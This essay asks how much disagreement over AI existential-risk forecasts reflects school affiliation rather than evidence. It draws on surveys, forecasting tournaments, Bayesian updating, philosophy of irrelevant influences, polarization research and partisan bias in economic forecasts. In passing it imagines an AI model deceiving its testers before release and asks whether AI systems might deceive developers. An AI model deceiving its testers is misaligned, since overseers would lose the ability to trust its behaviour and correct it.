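# How much of the disagreement over AI risk forecasts comes from school affiliation rather than evidence

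## Who forecasts AI risk, and how far apart are they?

AI risk forecasting is the practice of estimating the probability of large harms from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Computer scientists, economists, policy analysts, specialist forecasters and members of the public have all made such forecasts. Some informed people put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) below one in a thousand, while others put it above one in five. They may disagree because they have seen different evidence, because they belong to different schools, or both. A school here is a group of forecasters who share a discipline, a method, an ideology or an intellectual community.

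### What a probability forecast is, and how to score it

A probability forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely a defined event is, such as a 70% chance of rain in Chicago tomorrow. A dry day would not prove that forecast wrong, because it implied a 30% chance of no rain. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and a rule for combining their results.

The best-known scoring rule comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In the form most people use today, the scorer writes the forecast as a fraction, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the average over all the forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

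Weather forecasters of the time could often improve their scores by reporting probabilities that differed from what they believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a scoring rule that removed this incentive. Under the rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same forecaster claims certainty, the expected score is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. Brier tried the rule on ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his original scale of 0 to 2. A forecaster who knew only that it would rain on three of the ten days, and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42. The difference measures skill at telling one day from another.

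None of this helps yet with a forecast about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name two obstacles, slow feedback on accuracy and the difficulty of finding good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had known outcomes when it took stock. Those 38 were short-run questions on topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

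If there is no AI catastrophe by 2100, that outcome will do little to show whether a forecast of 1% or 10% was better. Both forecasters would have nearly perfect Brier scores (0.0001 and 0.01, where 0 is perfect). The first would have given the outcome a 99% probability and the second 90%, a ratio of only about 1.1. If humanity goes extinct instead, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) also objects to using probabilities here at all. He gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Someone could reasonably put the probability of a star at 1/3, based on the visible sides. But the evidence positively supports only 1/6, and as many as 4/6 of the sides could have stars. A single number can't express all three values. Lohn argues that someone who says 25% for an AI catastrophe might have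 solid grounds for 25% and against the rest, or might have almost no evidence either way. He suggests that some of the disagreement over AI risk may come from loose terminology.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued for publishing the numbers anyway in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He argued that people in policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter but seldom say what probability they start from. Published figures let a reader say "I am more worried than these people" and then explain why, even if every figure is wrong. That defense is mostly enough for studying disagreement, because comparing people requires only that they answer the same question, though often they did not.

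### Where the published numbers come from

Most figures come from one of three kinds of study. The oldest is the expert survey, in which researchers write to a large number of specialists and report the spread of their answers. The standard example for AI is Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One of their questions asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Three years on, the figure still serves as the human baseline: Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared it with the answers of 241 language models to the same question. (Kauk does not treat the models as independent judges, since they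 probably echo published polls from their training data.)

Surveys reach many researchers but examine each one's views in little depth. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire, and Grace and colleagues warn that respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Who chooses to answer may also skew the results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of them took an "existential-risk perspective" from the start.

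The organizers have a partial answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the group wrote to about 20,000 authors with an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 15% responded. The median was the same 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. This evidence makes it hard to argue that worried enthusiasts produced the result. It is weaker against Dietterich's objection, which concerns people who opened the survey, disliked it and left. AI Impacts thinks they were too few to matter, because only around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of those had probably gone before the third page, the first to mention human extinction.

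The second kind of study is the forecasting tournament, in which people give probabilities on precisely defined questions and are scored once the answers are known. Tournaments on world politics, several of them funded by the US government, showed that some ordinary volunteers predict such events unusually well. The best of them, called superforecasters, are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on mostly geopolitical questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months of discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments. Tournament forecasts therefore have more thought behind them than survey answers. But superforecasters earned their records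 on questions that closed within months or a few years, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to forecasts for the end of the century.

The standing panel is a newer design that falls between the survey and the tournament. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set one up to collect precise forecasts of what AI will do, who will adopt it and what effect it will have. Economists, computer scientists and superforecasters on the panel all answer the same question in the same month, so a difference between them cannot come from wording or timing, as it could in most comparisons between separate studies.

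The third kind is the adversarial collaboration, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. No decisive test of a claim about 2100 exists today, so participants in the AI risk projects have looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered sooner and whose answers would change someone's forecast of the larger outcome. These projects are small and slow. They measure the views of any profession poorly but are much better at showing why particular people disagree.

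### The people behind the numbers

In most studies, the AI researchers are people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. They know the technology well, but few study its long-run consequences. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced systems under control and how to find dangerous behavior before it does harm. Most people enter the field because they already think the danger is serious, so their high forecasts partly reflect who joins. Their published estimates are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent ones. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind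 and OpenAI, gave about 50% and no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These estimates can't be used to rank the three by how worried they are, because each person answered a different question.

Economists bring knowledge of growth, labor markets and the slow spread of past technologies. Policy researchers, at think tanks and universities, study how governments and companies respond to AI. In its first waves, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the organizers reweighted to match the US population. The specialists are usually called domain experts, meaning people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. The label can mislead, because an economist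 is a domain expert on wages but an outsider on whether an AI system might deceive its developers.

How a group is recruited can affect its forecast more than any argument does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, with a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and its mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers. The comparison is imperfect because the poll came more than two years later and used slightly different wording. Still, people who choose to attend such an event are an unusual sample, and that probably accounts for much of the roughly tenfold difference in medians.

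### Capability, economic effect, catastrophe and extinction

Two groups can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about its effects on society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates three stages: capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Capability forecasts cover what a system can do, such as when machines will beat humans at every task, while economic forecasts cover how the use of AI will affect jobs, wages and output. Answers change even when a question moves only slightly from capability toward economic effect. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* they gave the same chance only by 2116. Both questions were only about feasibility, and a machine able to do every task could presumably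 do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are 69 years apart.

Experts and superforecasters often agree about AI capabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made in spring 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will accept that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work). If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

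How far apart forecasters look depends on whether they are asked about catastrophe or extinction. The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The specialists gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including AI, by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 9%, roughly a twofold difference. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%, a sixfold difference.

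"Existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction but much narrower than catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines it as extinction, or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The question put to AI researchers included "severe disempowerment", which need not kill anyone. The researchers' 5% and a superforecaster's figure for extinction therefore refer to different events, but newspaper lists of "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability of AI disaster, tend to mix them.

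### Kinds of school, and the size of the gap

Forecasters can be grouped into schools by method as well as by discipline. Method is harder to see because it doesn't appear on a person's degree, but it can matter as much. Some forecasters begin with base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. Others extrapolate trends in computing power, or reason step by step from a theory of how intelligent systems behave. Grace and colleagues list several formal models for the arrival of human-level or similarly transformative AI. One that estimates the computing required by comparison with the brain has a median of 2052, while one that counts the insights still missing gives a date after 3000. Choosing either model settles most of a forecaster's answer before they look at any news about AI.

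Ideology means political and moral commitments, such as party, trust in markets or regulation, and attitudes to technical progress. An intellectual community is a set of people who read the same writers, attend the same meetings and often share funders. The community that comes up most in debates on AI risk is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. These memberships overlap. Superforecasters, for example, share a method and to some extent a community, but work in a wide range of professions.

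The most quoted measure of the gap comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues describe. By the end of the project, its "concerned" group gave a median 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, about 170 times the 0.12% median of its "skeptic" group. But the organizers recruited these people, eleven on each side, because they disagreed, so the ratio is weak evidence of how opinion is spread among everyone else. The groups also had different backgrounds. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants were all domain experts whom staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had suggested. The gap could therefore come from method, from community, or from what the specialists knew, and we can't tell which from the two medians alone.

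People who were not recruited for a study can also be this far apart. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their personal estimates of the probability of doom as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and below 0.01% for LeCun, though the estimates in its list do not all define doom the same way.

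## How could one tell school from evidence in a disagreement?

Two people can interpret the same finding correctly and disagree more than they did before. A forecast combines new evidence with what the forecaster already believed, and the rule for combining them doesn't determine what those initial beliefs should be. Separating school from evidence therefore requires examining people's initial beliefs as well as how they interpret new evidence.

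### The same evidence, two starting points

The rule is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is: how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

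new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two forecasters put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.1%, which are close to the medians of the concerned and skeptic groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Researchers then find evidence that is five times as probable if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't. The first forecaster's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.25, which is a probability of 56%. The second forecaster's probability rises to about 0.5%. Both have updated correctly, and the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55.

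The gap between the two forecasters has not changed in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Multiplying anyone's odds by five adds 1.61 to their log-odds, so the forecasters move from −1.39 and −6.91 to 0.22 and −5.30 and stay 5.52 apart.

That gap is a factor of 250 in odds. Moving the second forecaster up to where the first one began would take between three and four independent findings as strong as this one. Seven such findings would put both forecasters above 98%. So people with very different priors can eventually converge, but they may still disagree after a lot of honest updating. A widening gap in percentage points doesn't show that anyone has ignored the evidence.

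### Why knowing each other's numbers should help

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same priors can't disagree about the probability of an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

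They don't have to show each other any evidence because, according to Econlib's summary of a paper by Cowen and Hanson, a person's opinion already sums up everything that person knows.

Suppose two forecasters share a prior of 1%. One then sees private evidence that raises it to 20%, and the other sees private evidence that lowers it to 0.1%. They tell each other their new forecasts, which differ by a factor of 200, but not the evidence behind them. Because each knows the other's prior, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Going from 1% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 25, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes one of about a tenth. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 2.5, and both forecasters should settle at 2.4%.

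Nothing like this happens with AI risk, and the theorem's conditions help explain why. The most doubtful condition is common priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the assumption of identical priors problematic for practical disagreements in general. The assumption looks even more doubtful for an event with no precedent, because base rates and theory give such different starting points.

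Forecasters also lack common knowledge of each other's estimates, because survey respondents are anonymous and see each other's answers only as medians, and the published figures often refer to different events. Agreement also requires people to believe that the others are honest and rational. A skeptic who thinks the concerned forecasters have talked each other into their 20% won't treat that number as a summary of evidence, and a concerned forecaster who thinks the skeptics have never engaged with the arguments won't treat their number as one either. Bostrom and colleagues observe that disagreements often persist after thorough briefing and joint discussion, so even good communication may not be enough.

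The theorem can still help diagnose a disagreement. If two groups have exchanged their numbers and reasons and remain far apart, private information probably doesn't explain the gap. The remaining explanations are their priors, their ways of reading evidence, and their distrust of each other, all of which could come from the school a person happened to join.

### Oxford, Harvard and irrelevant influences

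A standard example of this problem in philosophy comes from G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements whose truth depends on how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction if they had studied at Oxford and reject it if they had studied at Harvard, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

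*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that has influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. It is difficult to say when such an influence undermines a belief. Learning that a hypnotist planted a belief should matter, but if irrelevant influences always undermined beliefs, people would have to give up nearly all of theirs, because everyone's beliefs have such influences behind them.

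One reply is that learning where a belief came from never gives someone reason to doubt it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova objects that this would let people dismiss even the most damning evidence that they had gone wrong, as long as it concerned how they formed the belief and not the subject itself. A hypnotist's victim, for example, could dismiss evidence that their belief came from hypnosis.

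Another reply is permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Gideon Rosen sees no need to call anyone irrational when a jury splits on a hard case or scientists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Permissivism fits AI forecasting fairly well, since people who value simple theories can reasonably read the same record differently from people who value theories that explain a lot. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because people can still fall short of their own standards, and learning how they came to a belief may reveal that they have. Miriam Schoenfield, who defends permissivism, thinks Cohen may have been in that position.

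Roger White argues that school affiliation raises no problem beyond ordinary disagreement. He thinks Cohen should be troubled that intelligent, informed people think he is wrong, however he or they reached their views. White imagines a Harvard with no graduate students, where Cohen has good reason to believe that any students it took would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but only because clever people who studied there would come to disagree with him.

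Vavova answers that the worry can remain even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator has brainwashed a whole population, their agreement is no reason to trust their beliefs. The two kinds of evidence also point to different mistakes. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably slipped, but when everyone from one university gets one answer and everyone from another gets the opposite, something systematic is affecting their answers. This matters for AI risk because a community whose members all agree could still share a bias that polling them would not reveal.

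White's other argument is harder to answer. It concerns the demand that Cohen find independent grounds for trusting his judgment before he keeps his belief. White warns that the same demand, applied everywhere, leads to general skepticism, because nobody can show that their own reasoning is reliable without using it.

Vavova accepts the warning and proposes a weaker rule. People must lose confidence only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are *mistaken*, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. In a thought experiment, you take part in a study, read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that a video they showed beforehand had primed half the participants to read the data that way, but they can't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd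 to reply that pet therapy does work, so you must not have been primed. There is now a 50% chance that you misread the data, and your confidence should fall.

By this rule Cohen should worry, because he thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well and had no independent reason to think Harvard was the one in error. He could relax if he had such a reason. Suppose W. V. Quine at Harvard had been charismatic and A. J. Ayer at Oxford dull (Vavova doesn't say they were). Harvard students would then have been more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charisma, and Cohen could notice that without assuming anything about the disputed distinction.

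An economist who learns that economists worry less about AI than safety researchers do can apply the same rule. Economists' study of how slowly earlier technologies spread is an independent reason to trust their school, but the claim that safety researchers exaggerate the danger is not, because that is the matter in dispute. Likewise, a safety researcher's years of testing AI systems might be an independent reason to trust safety researchers, but the claim that economists don't take the danger seriously is not.

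Often neither will have a clear answer. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases, in which learning about the influence is a cause for worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Most AI forecasters seem to be in this position, and the sensible response is to investigate further.

### Can polarization be rational?

So far both sides have agreed on what the evidence means, as in the Bayesian example, where both forecasters used a likelihood ratio of 5. If they read the same finding in opposite ways, it can push them apart even in log-odds. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can be rational, although many psychologists have treated it as irrational.

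Jern and colleagues imagine two spectators glancing at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning, but one concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they have different beliefs about who is playing white. Both reason soundly from the same board. The paper proves that two people who reason soundly must change their beliefs in the same direction if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. They can move in opposite directions when another factor also affects the evidence and they hold different beliefs about that factor.

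Jern and colleagues' main application is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and both sides became more convinced of their original view. Jern and colleagues suppose that a study finds the truth 90% of the time when expert opinion is right, but only 50% of the time when expert opinion is wrong, because of researchers' bias. A supporter who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't, can reasonably attribute the study that found no deterrence to bias. Under these assumptions, reading both studies raises the supporter's confidence in deterrence from 80% to about 88%, and lowers that of an opponent with the opposite beliefs from 20% to about 12%.

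Nobody knows whether the real participants thought like this, and Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule it out. They also discuss a case closer to AI, a 1991 study by Plous in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that the plant had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became surer that it is dangerous. The account is good news to someone who expects breakdowns and judges safety by whether they are caught, but bad news to someone who thinks a safe plant shouldn't break down. People could interpret an AI company catching its own model deceiving testers before release in much the same two ways.

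Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, tested how closely people match these ideal reasoners by giving 314 American adults a puzzle from Jern and colleagues' work. Participants judged which of two types of disease a patient had, after seeing how common each disease was and then two conflicting test results. In one condition, an ideal reasoner who started at 65% for the likelier type should have risen to 83%, whichever type that was, so people shown opposite starting figures should have moved apart. In that condition, 44.8% of participants grew more certain, compared with 30.5% in a control group, but the average change in certainty did not differ significantly between the two groups. People polarized less than ideal reasoners would have, apparently because they could keep only a couple of possibilities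 in mind at once. This is some reason to doubt that the mechanism alone could produce a very large gap, though a short online puzzle about invented diseases is very different from ten years in a profession.

Cohen could also have predicted how Oxford would change his opinion, which has no parallel in the chess game. On the standard Bayesian view, that should be impossible. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives the rule that your beliefs now must match your best estimate of your beliefs later. If you expect that a year at an AI safety organization will, on average, take your forecast from 5% to 20%, and you think the change will be rational, you should be at 20% already. If you don't move, you apparently expect the organization to persuade you of something for which you have no good evidence.

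Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that predictable shifts in belief can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure how to respond to it. The central example is a word puzzle. If you see P?A?ET and spot "planet", you know the string has a completion. If you spot nothing, you can't tell whether there is no word or you missed it, so you should lower your confidence only a little. Because the rises are larger than the falls, your confidence predictably rises on average.

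In Dorst's experiment, a fair coin decided whether each string had a completion. One group got strings with a completion when the coin landed heads, and the other got them when it landed tails. After four puzzles, average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Groups that drew marbles from urns, where the evidence was equally lopsided but easy to interpret, split much less. Dorst thinks communities affect their members in a similar way. In his account, a liberal university made him better at spotting evidence against the claim that guns increase safety, and a conservative town made an old friend better at spotting evidence for it, but neither became worse at reasoning.

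*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a LessWrong forum post defending the standard view, argues that the ambiguity disappears once someone states exactly what the person observed and how probable each observation was beforehand. A predictable shift is then a sign that the person's reasoning has fallen short somewhere. One commenter turned the objection into a bet. If Haley, the character in Dorst's example, is at 50% on heads now and expects to be at 52% after the puzzle, someone could buy a contract from her today that pays $1 on heads, for $0.50. They could also buy the right to receive, after the puzzle, a contract that pays $1 on tails, for the $0.48 she estimates it is worth. The two cost $0.98 and are certain to pay $1.

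Dorst's paper proves that nobody can exploit a single update of this kind with a set of bets, so Haley must have grounds for refusing the second trade. Another reader, replying to the commenter, asked why anyone would refuse to sell something now for more than they expect it to be worth to them a moment later. More damagingly, Dorst concedes that a person who looks ahead to the end of a long series of updates should expect to be less accurate at the end than at the start on the question that matters.

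That concession matters more for judging schools than who is right about rationality, since a school can be full of rational people and still give a predictably wrong answer. The coins in the experiment were fair, so accurate groups should have averaged about 50%. One group's average was 8 points too high and the other's was 14 points too low, and the experimenter could have predicted the direction of each error.

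### How school and forecast come to match

A correlation between school and forecast can arise in at least five ways, and they call for different responses.

People may join a school because of a view they already hold, as many AI safety researchers do. They would give high risk estimates even if the school had never existed. An easy way to check for this is to compare newcomers with veterans. If the gap between schools is as large among people in their first month as among those in their tenth year, the schools mostly attract people who already agree with them rather than changing their minds.

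Members of different schools may also see different evidence. Someone who tests AI systems sees them misbehave in ways that are never published in a journal, and an economic historian knows how many decades factories took to reorganize around electricity. In that case, people's school predicts their forecasts because it predicts what they know, which is reasonable. The gap between their forecasts should shrink when they talk. Some of it may remain if each has also become quicker to notice one kind of fact, as Dorst suggests, because nobody can recall and pass on years of small observations.

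People can agree on the facts and still use different models to interpret them, as the chess spectators did when they agreed about every piece on the board. People's training supplies some of the assumptions in their models, such as whether a more capable machine is just another input to production or an agent with its own aims, and members of a school may not think of these as assumptions. Exchanging facts won't resolve a disagreement that comes from such assumptions. The two sides have to find something observable that their models predict differently.

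Deference can also make forecasts within a school agree. It is reasonable to take a number from someone who knows more, and few people have time to build their own forecast of AI catastrophe from scratch. But if ten researchers say 20% because a respected colleague said 20%, a survey records ten opinions based on one person's evidence. Conformity, in which people adopt or keep a view because their friends hold it, is harder to defend. Both should produce forecasts that cluster tightly within a school, from members who struggle to reconstruct their number when asked.

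Incentives may affect what people believe or only what they report. Gelpí and colleagues describe motivated reasoning as possibly irrational for someone who wants the truth but sensible for someone who wants to protect a reputation or social position. The pressures on AI forecasters differ. A high risk forecast can help a safety organization raise money, a low one can help a company avoid regulation, and an academic may just want to avoid looking foolish in front of colleagues. A scoring rule such as Brier's helps by rewarding accurate forecasts, but only on questions that someone will be around to score.

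These processes reinforce one another, since a field that attracts worried people will contain more worried people to defer to. Assigning people to schools at random, as Dorst did with his puzzles, would separate the processes cleanly, but researchers can't assign careers that way.

### The between-school share

One can at least measure how strongly school correlates with forecasts. Variance is the average squared distance of forecasts from their overall mean, and the between-school share is the fraction of that variance that comes from differences between the schools' averages. The share is 0% if the schools have the same average, and 100% if the schools differ but everyone within a school gives the same forecast. Researchers have calculated similar breakdowns for real forecasts of AI progress, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with six invented people.

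| School | Forecast | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −2.20 |
| A | 20% | −1.39 |
| A | 40% | −0.41 |
| B | 0.1% | −6.91 |
| B | 1% | −4.60 |
| B | 5% | −2.94 |

In raw probabilities, school A averages 23.3%, school B averages 2.0%, and the overall mean is 12.7%. Each school's average is 10.65 points from that mean, so the differences between schools contribute 6 × 10.65², or about 681, to the sum of squares. The squared distances of the six forecasts from the mean add up to about 1,161. Differences between schools therefore account for 681/1,161, or 59%, of the total. The same steps in log-odds give school averages of −1.33 and −4.82, a between-school sum of 18.2, a total of 27.8 and a share of 66%.

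The choice of scale changes which disagreements count as large. In raw probabilities, school A accounts for 97% of the disagreement within schools, because 10% and 40% are much further apart than 0.1% and 5%. In log-odds, school B accounts for 83% of it, because its highest forecast is fifty times its lowest.

Log-odds are the better scale for this purpose. If all six people see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5, and update correctly, school's share of the disagreement stays at 66% in log-odds. In raw probabilities it rises from 59% to 76%, even though the schools matter no more than before. However, the difference between 0.1% and 1% is more than twice as large in log-odds as the difference between 20% and 40%, and many people who answer 0.1% in a survey mean little more than "very unlikely". Log-odds are also undefined for an answer of 0%. It is safest to calculate the share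 on both scales.

Small samples inflate the share. If these six forecasts were split at random into two groups of three, the share would average 20%, and one split in ten would exactly match the division in the table. Recruitment can inflate the share much more, because a project that picks its participants from the two ends of the range, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration did, will find a high share whatever the state of opinion in general. Careless answers lower the share by adding scatter within schools.

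Even a high share from a large and representative sample wouldn't prove bias. If you asked a hundred geologists and a hundred water diviners where to drill a well, the share might be close to 100%, but the geologists would still have the better evidence. The share measures the size of the difference between schools but doesn't show which of the five routes produced it. A low share wouldn't show that the forecasts are sound either, since two schools can make the same mistake.

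### Four tests

Getting further takes four questions, which apply to economics, climate and geopolitics as well as to AI.

The first step is to test whether school predicts forecasts, which the between-school share measures. If it doesn't, there is little left to explain. The test has to compare forecasts made on the same question at the same date. It should also group forecasters into schools in more than one way, because a gap between professions may really be a gap between methods or political outlooks that are more common in one profession than another.

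Another test is whether school predicts errors. If members of one school consistently forecast too high and members of another too low, something besides evidence is influencing their forecasts, however reasonable each person may be. The word-puzzle groups would fail this test. If one school is simply more accurate, the gap looks more like a difference in knowledge. This is the most informative of the tests, but also the hardest to run on AI, because it requires known outcomes. Short-run questions about AI can provide some, but a school that is good at forecasting benchmark scores might still be bad at forecasting catastrophe.

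A disagreement can persist even when both sides update perfectly on new evidence, because two people who agree on a likelihood ratio stay exactly as far apart in log-odds as they were before. A more revealing test is to ask both sides in advance what they expect to see and how much each result would change their forecasts, then compare their later forecasts with those answers. If people said they would change their forecasts and didn't, different priors can't excuse it. If the two sides change their forecasts in opposite directions on the same news, their models differ, and the next step is to find out where.

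One test is whether exchanging arguments narrows the gap. Following Aumann, a gap that comes from private information should shrink once people share their numbers and reasons, but one that comes from priors or models may not. People sometimes converge because they have learned something, and sometimes because they are tired of arguing or most of the room disagrees with them. If they answer again in private some months later and return to their original views, they probably had not been persuaded.

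## Do economic forecasts follow school or party?

Economists regularly publish forecasts of growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and anyone can check them within a year or so. That makes economics a good place to test whether a forecaster's school of thought predicts their forecasts and their errors. The main obstacle is that many surveys keep forecasters anonymous, so outsiders can't tell who belongs to which school.

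The Wall Street Journal's Economic Forecasting Survey publishes its forecasters' names. Most of the forecasters work at banks, and others at consulting firms and universities. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used the names to look up party affiliations, then compared Republicans' forecasts with Democrats' over nearly four decades.

### Party and growth forecasts

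The economists' political affiliations came from campaign donations, voter registrations and work histories, such as a job in a president's administration. Lakdawala reports in The Conversation that these records showed the affiliations of 122 of the more than 300 economists in the sample.

Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* found that under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did, a gap equal to 10–15% of average growth. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made nearly the same forecasts.

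Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) gave the averages in July 2023, in slides on an earlier version of the study. That version covered 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans from 1986 to 2023. These are their average forecasts of GDP growth two quarters ahead:

| | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic president | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Republican president | 2.68% | 3.11% |

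In a stricter comparison that adjusts for each forecaster's usual optimism and each month's economic conditions, the gap between the parties shifts by 0.45 points when the president's party changes. The shift stays between 0.37 and 0.50 points when any one president is left out, so the result doesn't depend on Donald Trump or any other single president.

Party still accounts for only a small part of the disagreement among forecasters. Two groups of equal size whose averages differ by 0.4 points add 0.2², or 0.04, to the variance. In a February 2023 draft by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, the total variance of the two-quarter forecasts was about 0.97, which would make party's share about 4%. That is too low, because the total also includes changes in the economy from month to month. Removing those changes and each forecaster's usual optimism leaves a variance of about 0.37, which would make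 the share about 11%. The true share under Republican presidents is probably between 4% and 11%.

Kay and colleagues conclude that partisan optimism made the Republicans less accurate. According to the July slides, the Republicans' average forecast missed actual growth by 3.16 points under Republican presidents, while the Democrats' missed it by 2.96. Under Democratic presidents, the Republicans' error was 1.39 points and the Democrats' was 1.33.

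Their conclusion fits the record, but the record contains few independent tests. All four US recessions between 1986 and 2023 began under Republican presidents. Forecasters rarely see a recession coming, so the more optimistic group was likely to do worse in those years, whatever the reason for its optimism. Republican forecasters' optimism would have led to smaller errors if the recessions had come at other times.

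Party made no detectable difference to the other forecasts. The estimated effects were 0.10 points for inflation, 0.05 for the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and 0.01 for both unemployment and the ten-year bond yield, all within the margin of error.

### Why growth and not inflation?

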